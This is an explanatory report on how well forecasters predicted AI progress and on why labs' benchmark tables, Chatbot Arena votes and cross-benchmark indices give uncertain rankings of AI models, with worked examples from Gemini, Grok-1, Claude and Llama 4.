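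He has been less right about learning on the job, where models made clear gains only in late 2026. His "drop-in remote worker" has not arrived, since none of the models in Epoch AI's office test met its standard for employees. His forecast has about a year left to come true.

### Todd's review of recent forecasts

Todd's review covers 18 months of progress up to October 2026. It compares the same kinds of forecasters but does not directly score the forecasts of 2023.

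Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
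| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were well above average, so most people missed by even more. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

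The cautious forecasters were right about some things. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

Forecasts for 2025 were also better than Todd's headline suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of that year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, the computer-use test, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%.

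But many of those forecasters had already seen a large jump when they answered. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3 beat the median FrontierMath forecast made before OpenAI announced its results, and did so a year early. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers. Forecasters seem fairly good at extending a trend they can see but bad at anticipating a new method, as the researchers of 2023 were.

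Optimistic forecasts can be badly wrong too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed, including Musk's and one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its results are weak evidence about the average forecast.

### What forecasters expect now

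The range of forecasts is still very wide. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In April and May 2026 it asked the panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

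The institute had earlier reported this panel's forecast as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030, and the institute corrected the wording.

Other forecasters moved sharply in the opposite direction in November 2026, after METR concluded in a study that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies about the researchers.

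Aschenbrenner assumed that hardware and algorithms had each been adding half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. To double the combined yearly gain while hardware grows at its old rate, algorithms would have to add one and a half orders of magnitude a year, three times their old rate. Cotra allows for two to three times the old rate.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which the two matter equally:

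pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

If *C* grows only at its usual rate, doubling the pace takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, which she compares to giving each of them ten days of work for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

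If better AI speeds up research, which produces even better AI, this acceleration could compound. Cotra writes that a "naive extrapolation" would then give superintelligence within a year. That requires several things to be true:

- METR is right about the speedup and its cause.
- AI's contribution grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.
- A shortage of computing power for experiments does not cancel out the gains.
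- Progress in AI research carries over to nearly all other cognitive work.

The third condition is hard to meet even under her own formula. Because of the square root, another tenfold increase in labor would make algorithmic progress only about 3.2 times as fast. The result also depends on labor and computing power mattering equally. If labor counted for only a third, it would take an eight- to 27-fold speedup in labor to explain today's pace, and further gains in labor would help even less.

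The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also changed its dates. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, the step to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

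In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to a 2027 forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would choose its AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. Each of them also gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

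| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's judgment about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's effect on research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
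| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods' agreement is less impressive than it looks because they rely heavily on evidence about one company. The first method keeps only the simulated futures that match the speedup the group now infers from METR's study, and these are the fastest ones. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given that speedup less than a 4% chance. Selecting futures this way is reasonable if the model is sound, but a surprise this large may mean that it isn't. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the surprise and reached no firm conclusion.

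The panel's later dates have a different weakness. Its members answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's study, and superforecasters have recently been the slowest to anticipate progress. But underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't make them wrong about every office job, and they were right to expect little economic effect so far.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI researchers can be tested at the end of 2027, at the same time as Aschenbrenner's. The panel's dates will take much longer to test unless AI reaches the milestone early.

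## Why do labs' published scores make an unreliable ranking?

When a lab launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with its rivals'. These tables are a poor way to rank labs because the lab chooses the tests and prompts, often copies its rivals' scores from older reports, and rarely gives a margin of error. The table Google published when it launched Gemini in December 2023 had most of these problems.

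### Did Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4?

Gemini Ultra was the largest version of Google's Gemini 1.0. In *Introducing Gemini* (2023), Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, wrote that Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. They also said it was the first model to outperform human experts on a test called MMLU. Outsiders could not check these claims, because Google did not plan to release Ultra until early 2024.

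*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test made up of almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions that students collected from practice exams and other free sources online. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. People hired online who had no special training got 34.5% right.

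The team estimated the "human expert" score of 89.8% without having a group of experts take the test. They used the scores of 95th-percentile candidates on the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, and made "an educated guess" where they had no figure. Ultra scored 90.04%, but a lead of a quarter of a point over a partly guessed number is weak evidence that it outperforms experts.

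Whether Ultra beat GPT-4 depended on how the two models took the test. In the usual setting, the prompt contains five questions with their correct answers, followed by the new question, and the model replies with a letter. For its headline score, Google used a longer procedure:

1. The model writes 32 separate chains of thought, each ending in an answer. The software picks words partly at random, so the chains differ.
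2. The 32 answers count as votes.
3. If the most popular answer has enough votes, it becomes the model's answer.
4. If not, the software ignores all 32 chains and uses the answer the model gives without writing out any reasoning.

Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains choose B, the answer is B. If B is the most common choice but only 12 chains choose it, the model instead uses the answer it gives without reasoning step by step. Google set the threshold for each model separately, using questions outside the main test.

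The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, gives enough detail to compare the two models in four settings:

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| One answer without reasoning, in Google's tests | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains, plain vote | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains, vote with a threshold | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led in the first three settings, though only barely in the second. Ultra led in the last because the threshold raised its score by five points and GPT-4's by almost nothing. Google's explanation is that voting can lower a model's score when its chains disagree, and this apparently happened to Ultra much more often.

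The last row is a fair comparison in one sense, since both models used the same procedure, each with its own threshold. But Google invented the procedure, and it happened to suit Google's model. Google was less careful on its product page, which put Ultra's 90.0% beside the 86.4% GPT-4 scored in the setting with five examples, and mentioned the "different prompting techniques" in a footnote. This made Ultra's lead 3.6 points, compared with 2.7 when both models used the same procedure.

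### What happened when outsiders ran the tests

Gemini Pro, the next size down, was available immediately. Within weeks, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, tested it in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*. They gave Gemini Pro and its rivals identical prompts and published their code. Four of their tests also appear in Google's report, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

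| Test | Gemini Pro (Google) | GPT-3.5 (Google) | Gemini Pro (Akter) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Akter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 71.8% | 70.0% | 65.2% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 57.1% | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.0% | 66.6% | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| HumanEval | 67.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 74.4% |

Gemini Pro won all four comparisons in Google's table but lost all four in the independent one. It also scored slightly lower on every other English task that Akter and colleagues tried, though it translated better into the languages it supported.

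The largest change is in GPT-3.5's HumanEval score. Google had used the 48.1% that OpenAI published in March 2023, but OpenAI had since updated the model. On GSM8K, Google scored Gemini Pro on its most common answer across 32 attempts but used a GPT-3.5 score from a prompt with five examples.

Gemini Pro chose option D on MMLU far more often than the other models, and it had trouble with arithmetic on long numbers. With its safety filters on, it responded to only 28% of the questions about human sexuality, so the group switched the filters off.

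However, an independent score is not automatically right. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, retested 25 models with HELM, Stanford's open-source testing software, and got 70.0% for Gemini Pro, much closer to Google's 71.8% than to the 65.2% that Akter and colleagues had found. One possible reason for the lower score is that Akter's group read only the first character of each reply and marked the answer wrong if the letter came later.

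Some of the other models in the Stanford test moved further:

| Model | Developer's MMLU score | HELM score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 77.6% | 77.8% |

When Mai and Liang tested models with standard prompts, all eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by three points on average, while the 17 open-weight models scored half a point higher on average. Claude 2.1 went from just ahead of the open-weight model Mixtral to four points behind it. Developers of open-weight models may report scores more carefully because anyone can check them, but the standard prompts may also have suited the closed models less well. Claude 3, for example, replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang told it to answer with a single letter.

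Scores also depend on the software used to mark the test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU after Meta's LLaMA models scored very differently from Meta's published figures. Across all these sources, GPT-4's MMLU score ranges from 82.4% to 87.3%. That range is wider than any lead Google claimed over GPT-4, although OpenAI's updates to the model may account for part of it.

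### The edited demonstration

Google also released a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. For instance, it recognized a duck as someone drew it. Deseret News (2023) quotes a note under the video, in which Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's replies.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson found that nobody had spoken to Gemini and that it had not watched live video, neither of which was in the note. Google told her that it had used typed prompts and still frames from the footage.

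Google had described some of this on the day of the launch. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) shows that when Gemini was given only a picture of a fist, it described a person knocking on a door. It recognized rock, paper, scissors when given all three hand shapes together with the words "Hint: it's a game." In another test, Gemini had to follow a ball hidden under one of three cups. The prompt explained how to record the ball's position and gave two worked examples, but Gemini still sometimes got the position wrong when the person swapped two empty cups.

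Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were genuine (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). They may well have been, but the video hid how much help Gemini got, so viewers could not tell what it would do for them. A rival's unedited demonstration would have looked worse even if the rival's model was just as good.

### Grok-1 and the Hungarian mathematics exam

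Contamination, which OpenAI had checked for in GPT-4's exams, can also change a ranking. In Google's report, Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, well below GPT-4's 95.3%. Google then trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web pages that matched the test's practice questions, and its score rose to 96.0%. That score used a slightly different prompt, with which GPT-4 scored 92.3%, so a tiny amount of extra training was enough to put Ultra ahead. To its credit, Google used the lower score in its main table.

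Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged in *Announcing Grok* (2023) that the usual benchmarks are on the web and that Grok-1 might have trained on them by accident. So xAI also gave the models Hungary's national high school mathematics exam from May 2023, which was published after xAI had collected its training data. Every model got the same prompt, and people at xAI marked the answers by hand.

| Test | Grok-1 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
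|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| MMLU | 73.0% | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 63.2% | 70% | 67% |
| Hungarian exam | 59% | 55% | 68% |

Grok-1 came last on the three public benchmarks but second on the new exam. Claude 2 scored 25 points higher than Grok-1 on GSM8K but four points lower on the exam.

The evidence that Claude 2 had seen the GSM8K questions is thin. The school-leaving exam covers harder mathematics than GSM8K, so a model could be good at GSM8K and mediocre at the exam. This was also a single exam, marked by the company that made one of the models. Grok-1 and Claude 2 both got a C, and the four-point difference between them could easily be luck.

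The exam is better evidence about Grok-1 itself. Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5 by about six points on GSM8K and by 18 on the exam, where GPT-3.5 got 41%. If Grok-1's benchmark scores had come from contamination, its lead should have shrunk on the exam's new questions.

The xAI and Google tables came out about a month apart and give different scores for the same rival models. Claude 2's MMLU score is 75.0% in xAI's table and 78.5% in Google's. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, GPT-4 scores 42.5% in xAI's table and 52.9% in Google's, and Google had run that test itself.

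### How much of a gap is luck?

HumanEval has only 164 problems. In each one, the model reads a description of a small function and writes the Python code for it. A different set of 164 equally hard problems would have given each model a slightly different score. If a model gets a fraction *s* of *n* problems right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

For GPT-4's 67%, this is 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/164), or about 7 percentage points.

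| Model | HumanEval score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 70% | 63–77% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 60–74% |
| Grok-1 | 63.2% | 56–71% |

These ranges overlap so much that the scores hardly separate the three models. The largest gap, 6.8 points between Claude 2 and Grok-1, is smaller than its margin of error of about 10 points, which is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared margins. Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on HumanEval, 74.4% to 67.0%, was also within the margin, although Google counted HumanEval among the 30 benchmarks on which Ultra set a record.

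That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of problems. The models attempted the same problems, so a better method looks only at the ones where their results differed. Claude 2 solved about 11 more problems than Grok-1. If it solved 14 that Grok-1 failed and failed three that Grok-1 solved, the margin of error would be about 5 points and the lead would probably be real. If the numbers were 30 and 19, the margin would be about 8 points and the lead could be luck. The companies' tables give only the totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

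Longer tests reduce the margin of error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many questions. Separating scores of 67% and 70% would take about 1,800 problems if only the totals were compared. MMLU's main test has about 14,000 questions, so its margin is only around half a point. Ultra and GPT-4 therefore changed places on MMLU because the procedure changed, not because of luck in the choice of questions.

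### Which tests, and are the answers right?

A lab can make its model appear to rank higher by choosing tests that favor it. On HumanEval alone, Claude 2 would have ranked above GPT-4. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between 2022 and late 2025. With so many available, a lab can leave out a bad result without anyone noticing.

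Different tests can rank the same models differently. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that progress on one benchmark can come with worse results on another. Most of the models were variants of a few open-weight ones, so the pattern may be weaker among the big labs' flagship models.

A lab can also choose which models to compare its own with. According to xAI, Grok-1 beat every other model in its "compute class" and lost only to models trained with far more data and computing power. OpenAI had not disclosed how much of either it used for GPT-4, so readers could not check where xAI had set the upper limit of the class.

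Some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the official key, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Hu, Liang and colleagues looked for suspicious questions by running small models of increasing strength 20 times on each one. Stronger models should do better, so a question on which they do clearly worse may be faulty. With one family of models, this method flagged 32% of the questions in MMLU and 56% of those in GPQA.

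Those percentages are not error rates. Epoch AI estimated GPQA's error rate at only about 8%, and a hard question with a tempting wrong option could also mislead a stronger model more consistently than a weak one that guesses. But the examples Hu and colleagues inspected did include faulty questions and faulty scoring. Even a low rate of such faults matters near the top of the scale. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, and one that scores 97% has probably memorized some of the mistakes.

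When the best models all score about the same, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer rank them. Akhtar and colleagues compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 benchmarks and rated 29 of them highly saturated. Longer tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

The figure of 29 depends on the team's debatable choice to use the square root of the number of questions in the error formula, which was meant to stop huge tests from dominating the results. HumanEval's 164 problems then count as about 13, which makes models look harder to tell apart than they are. When the team used the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although most moved only to a neighboring category and their order hardly changed.

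### What makes a comparison fair

The simplest improvement is to give every model the same prompts, as Akter and colleagues did, though identical wording can still favor one model. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that a benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question, while a model's answer can change with the phrasing. Testing several wordings would show how much of a model's lead comes from the prompt. If a model needs its own instructions, as Claude 3 did, the tester should publish them.

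For a fair comparison, the models also need the same tools and a similar amount of computation. If only one model is allowed to write 32 chains of thought, run code or search the web, the difference in scores partly reflects the scaffolds around the models.

Fresh questions are the best protection against contamination. Google wrote a private programming test, Natural2Code, to avoid it, and Ultra led GPT-4 by one point on that test, compared with seven on HumanEval. Contamination may not be the cause of the difference, since Google did its own test of GPT-4 for Natural2Code but used OpenAI's older score for HumanEval. Fresh questions also have to be replaced as they age.

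An outside tester should run the comparison, preferably with questions that no lab has seen. When xAI reported strong results for Grok 4 on the ARC puzzles in 2025, ARC Prize tested the model again on a set that xAI could not access, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Outside testing isn't always practical. Grok-1, whose parameters xAI had released, needed eight high-end processors and ran so slowly that Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* tested it on only three of MMLU's 57 subjects.

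Finally, the scores need error bars, and the tester should publish the result for each question so that others can calculate the margin of error on the gap between two scores. Mai and Liang released every prompt and answer from their test.

Even when a comparison meets all these conditions, evaluators must choose whether to test models in a standard setup or in the best one each developer can find. On Google's own MMLU figures, GPT-4 would have ranked above Gemini Ultra in the standard setup but below it in the best one. The standard setup is easier to check but can underestimate a model, as the early agent tests did. Reporting both results would be reasonable, with the same limit on computation for every model.

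## What do users' votes show about which model is better?

According to users' votes, OpenAI had the best chatbot for most of 2023, Anthropic narrowly overtook it in March 2024, and by March 2026 the top four companies were almost level. The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. Labs can't pick the questions the way they do for their launch tables, and a model can't memorize answers to new questions in advance. But most votes are about short, everyday conversations, so a model can get much better at difficult work without winning many more votes.

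### How votes become ratings

LMSYS, a research group from several universities, launched the site in spring 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one answer is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

At first the site used Elo, the chess rating system, in which recent games count for more. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a model's strength stays the same and fits all the votes at once. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings, then

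*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the decided votes. If A leads by 20 points, the power is about 0.89 and A should win only 53%. (The site counts a tie as half a win, so when there are ties these percentages are average scores.)

### Who led in 2023 and 2024

The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), had the small open-weight model Vicuna-13B at the top, but GPT-4 had not joined yet. By July, GPT-4 was first and two versions of Claude were second and third, according to *Chatbot Arena compares chatbots side by side*. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), from the university's institute for human-centered AI, gives the top ten in early 2024:

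| Rank | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI |
| 2 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI |
| 3 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | OpenAI |
| 4 | Mistral Medium | Mistral |
| 5 | Claude 1 | Anthropic |
| 6 | Claude 2.0 | Anthropic |
| 7 | Mixtral | Mistral |
| 8 | Gemini Pro | Google |
| 9 | Claude 2.1 | Anthropic |
| 10 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI |

Google did much better with the version of Gemini Pro in its chatbot, Bard, which went straight to second place in January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4*. Bard could search the web and GPT-4 in the arena could not, so the votes partly compared products rather than models. No Grok model made the top ten until Grok-2, which tied for second place in August 2024.

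Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on March 26, 2024, according to ForkLog. The programmer Simon Willison said it had taken a year for anyone to catch up with GPT-4 (Willison 2024). But Opus was rated only two points higher, at 1253 to GPT-4 Turbo's 1251 (Tom's Guide, *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*). A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes. Even 10,000 direct votes between two models leave a margin of error of about seven rating points, so Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were effectively tied.

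### Why some newer models ranked lower

Voters ranked Claude 1 above Claude 2.0, and Claude 2.0 above Claude 2.1. One likely reason is that the newer models declined to answer more often. Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 was much more likely than Claude 2.0 to decline a question rather than answer it falsely. That helps people who need reliable facts, but voters often prefer a confident answer and may not check it. In nearly 50,000 comparisons from the arena, answers that refused on ethical grounds also won clearly less often than ordinary answers.

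Voters' tastes may not fully explain Claude 1.3's lead over Claude 2.0, since Claude 1.3 also scored slightly higher on Stanford's HELM tests. However, a model can also lose points under HELM's standard prompts for the way it answers, as Claude 3 did, and Claude 2 had done better than Claude 1.3 on the bar exam.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. In December 2023, the March version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, enough for the older model to win about 57% of votes. LMSYS suggested three possible reasons: the arena's users might have changed over the summer, the retired March version had never faced the newest models, or people might really prefer it. To test these, LMSYS put the March version back on the site. It still did well after 1,000 new votes, which makes the first two explanations less likely.

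### What voters notice and what they miss

Arena users ask about a wide range of topics. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts into 600 topics, and the largest made up only 1% of the total. But they expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers. The average conversation also had just 1.3 turns, so few votes depend on whether a model can stay on task for hours or recover from its own mistakes.

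The kind of question makes a big difference to how far apart two models seem. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker open-weight model Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Programming games in Python | 97% |
| Multi-threaded programs in C and C++ | 87% |
| Writing poetry | 67% |
| Planning a trip | 58% |
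| Recommending films | 53% |

Voters also miss errors. The team had graduate students judge 160 of the arena's comparisons again, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts online. Voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (79% to 90%). But the voters' mistakes made the models look closer than they were. GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 in 76% of the comparisons according to voters, and in 83% or 89% according to the two experts. On the rating scale, these win rates correspond to a lead of about 200 points for voters and 270 to 370 for experts.

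Voters agreed with careful fact-checkers most of the time, so *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that leaderboards like this one measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Its conclusion is still a fair warning about close contests, where a small advantage in presentation can decide which model ranks higher.

### Correcting for style

People tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold text and lists. In August 2024, the arena's team tried to separate the effect of style on votes from the effect of content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added these style features to the Bradley–Terry calculation, almost as if length were another competitor with its own rating.

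For each vote, the calculation divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their total length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly the same length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The other three features are calculated the same way. The fitted model then estimates how much of a win comes from style, and the ratings reflect the rest.

Length mattered by far the most, with about eight times the effect of lists, the next largest. These are some of the changes in overall rank:

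| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

On harder prompts, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first. It helped explain why Claude had ranked below its reputation and why the small GPT-4o mini had looked as good as far larger models.

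The correction can also go too far. Explaining the reasoning step by step usually makes an answer longer and may make it more accurate, so removing the effect of length also removes some credit for quality. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomized trials. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Llama 4

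Willison (2025) points out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by 2025 investors were using arena ratings to help judge companies worth billions of dollars. Labs therefore had a strong reason to do well there. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that the arena's rules favored a few large companies.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" first criticizes private testing. Some companies could enter many unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

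A company that privately tests many versions and releases the one with the highest rating can gain an advantage through luck alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each private rating has a standard error of five points. The highest rating will then be about ten points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually correct that error, but the company would still have found the version that arena voters like best.

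The second complaint was that the arena gave big companies more data to learn from. It showed their closed models more often and removed fewer of them, so those companies collected more prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues found that training on arena data could raise a model's score on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112%. ArenaHard uses prompts from the arena but has a language model as the judge, so this figure does not measure how many more human votes a company's model would win.

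LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, thanking the researchers and saying it planned improvements as a result of their discussions. It defended its mission as scientific evaluation based on real-world use. But real-world use doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because the choice of which results to publish can mislead people even if every vote is honest.

Llama 4 had already provided an example earlier that month. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version it had customized to appeal to human voters. The model people could download was different, so anyone who picked Llama 4 because of its arena rating would not have received the model that was rated. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. The arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added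 the downloadable version to the site and changed its policies.

### Does a smaller gap in votes mean a smaller gap in capability?

Stanford HAI's yearly reports show the top models getting closer together. They give each gap as a percentage of the lower rating, which is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in early 2024 would have roughly halved the percentages without changing any expected win rate, which depends only on the difference between two ratings. Points and win rates are more useful:

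| Date | Models compared | Reported gap | Points | Top model's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1st and 10th | 11.9% | about 130 | 68% |
| Early 2025 | 1st and 10th | 5.4% | about 70 | 60% |
| Early 2026 | 1st and 15th | – | about 46 | 57% |

The percentages come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the last row comes from its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If the top 15 models spanned 46 points, first and tenth place were at most 46 points apart.

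The gap between two models' ranks doesn't measure the gap between labs, because a lab can fill the places just below its best model with slightly different versions of it. In early 2026, Anthropic had five of the top 15 models and Google had four. Comparing each company's best model avoids this. The top four companies were 97 points apart in the 2025 report and 22 in the 2026 report, when Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI led Google by 205 points in early 2023, enough to win about 76% of votes, but trailed it by 13 in March 2026.

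A change that large must partly reflect real progress by Google. The smaller differences are much less certain because they depend on which version of the ratings is used. In the first report, the best Chinese model was 23 points behind the best American one in February 2025. In the second, which uses ratings corrected for style, the gap that month was five points.

Models' shares of the vote can also converge when their capabilities are still far apart. Suppose two models answer 95% of prompts equally well, but the weaker one fails the hardest 5% and loses every vote on them. The better model would win 52.5% of all votes, a lead of only about 17 rating points. As more models become good enough for everyday questions, fewer of the arena's prompts can separate them. Tests of other skills can still show larger gaps. In the 2026 report, the top 15 models were about four percentage points apart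 on a test of broad knowledge but about 21 apart on a test of using software tools, although the two lists contain different models.

Voters' standards have changed too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change during 2024, so voters had not become worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

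This is reassuring about the order of the models, but pickier voters can still shrink the gaps between them. If a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie, each such vote pulls the two ratings together. If 70% of all votes are decided and one model wins 70% of those, it leads by 100 points. If the decided share falls to 62% and the model still wins 70% of decided votes, its lead falls to about 88, although neither model has changed.

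Some newer sites collect votes on harder work. Copilot Arena asks programmers to compare code suggestions, SciArena covers questions about scientific papers, and *DSArena* (2026) has people compare complete data analyses, including the final report. These votes should separate strong models better than votes on film recommendations do, if voters know enough to spot a bad analysis in a well-presented report.

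## How is a lead turned into months?

A lead in months is the time it takes a rival to reach the leader's level. To calculate one, someone has to put the models on a common scale, decide what counts as catching up, and look up the release dates. Epoch AI built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from benchmark scores. It suggests that Anthropic was about a year behind OpenAI in 2023, although other reasonable calculations with similar data give as little as four months.

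### One scale from many benchmarks

Two models may have no tests in common, because GSM8K is far too easy for the models of 2026 and FrontierMath would have been far too hard for the chatbots of 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Epoch AI uses to link such tests. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the work, and two of its researchers took part.

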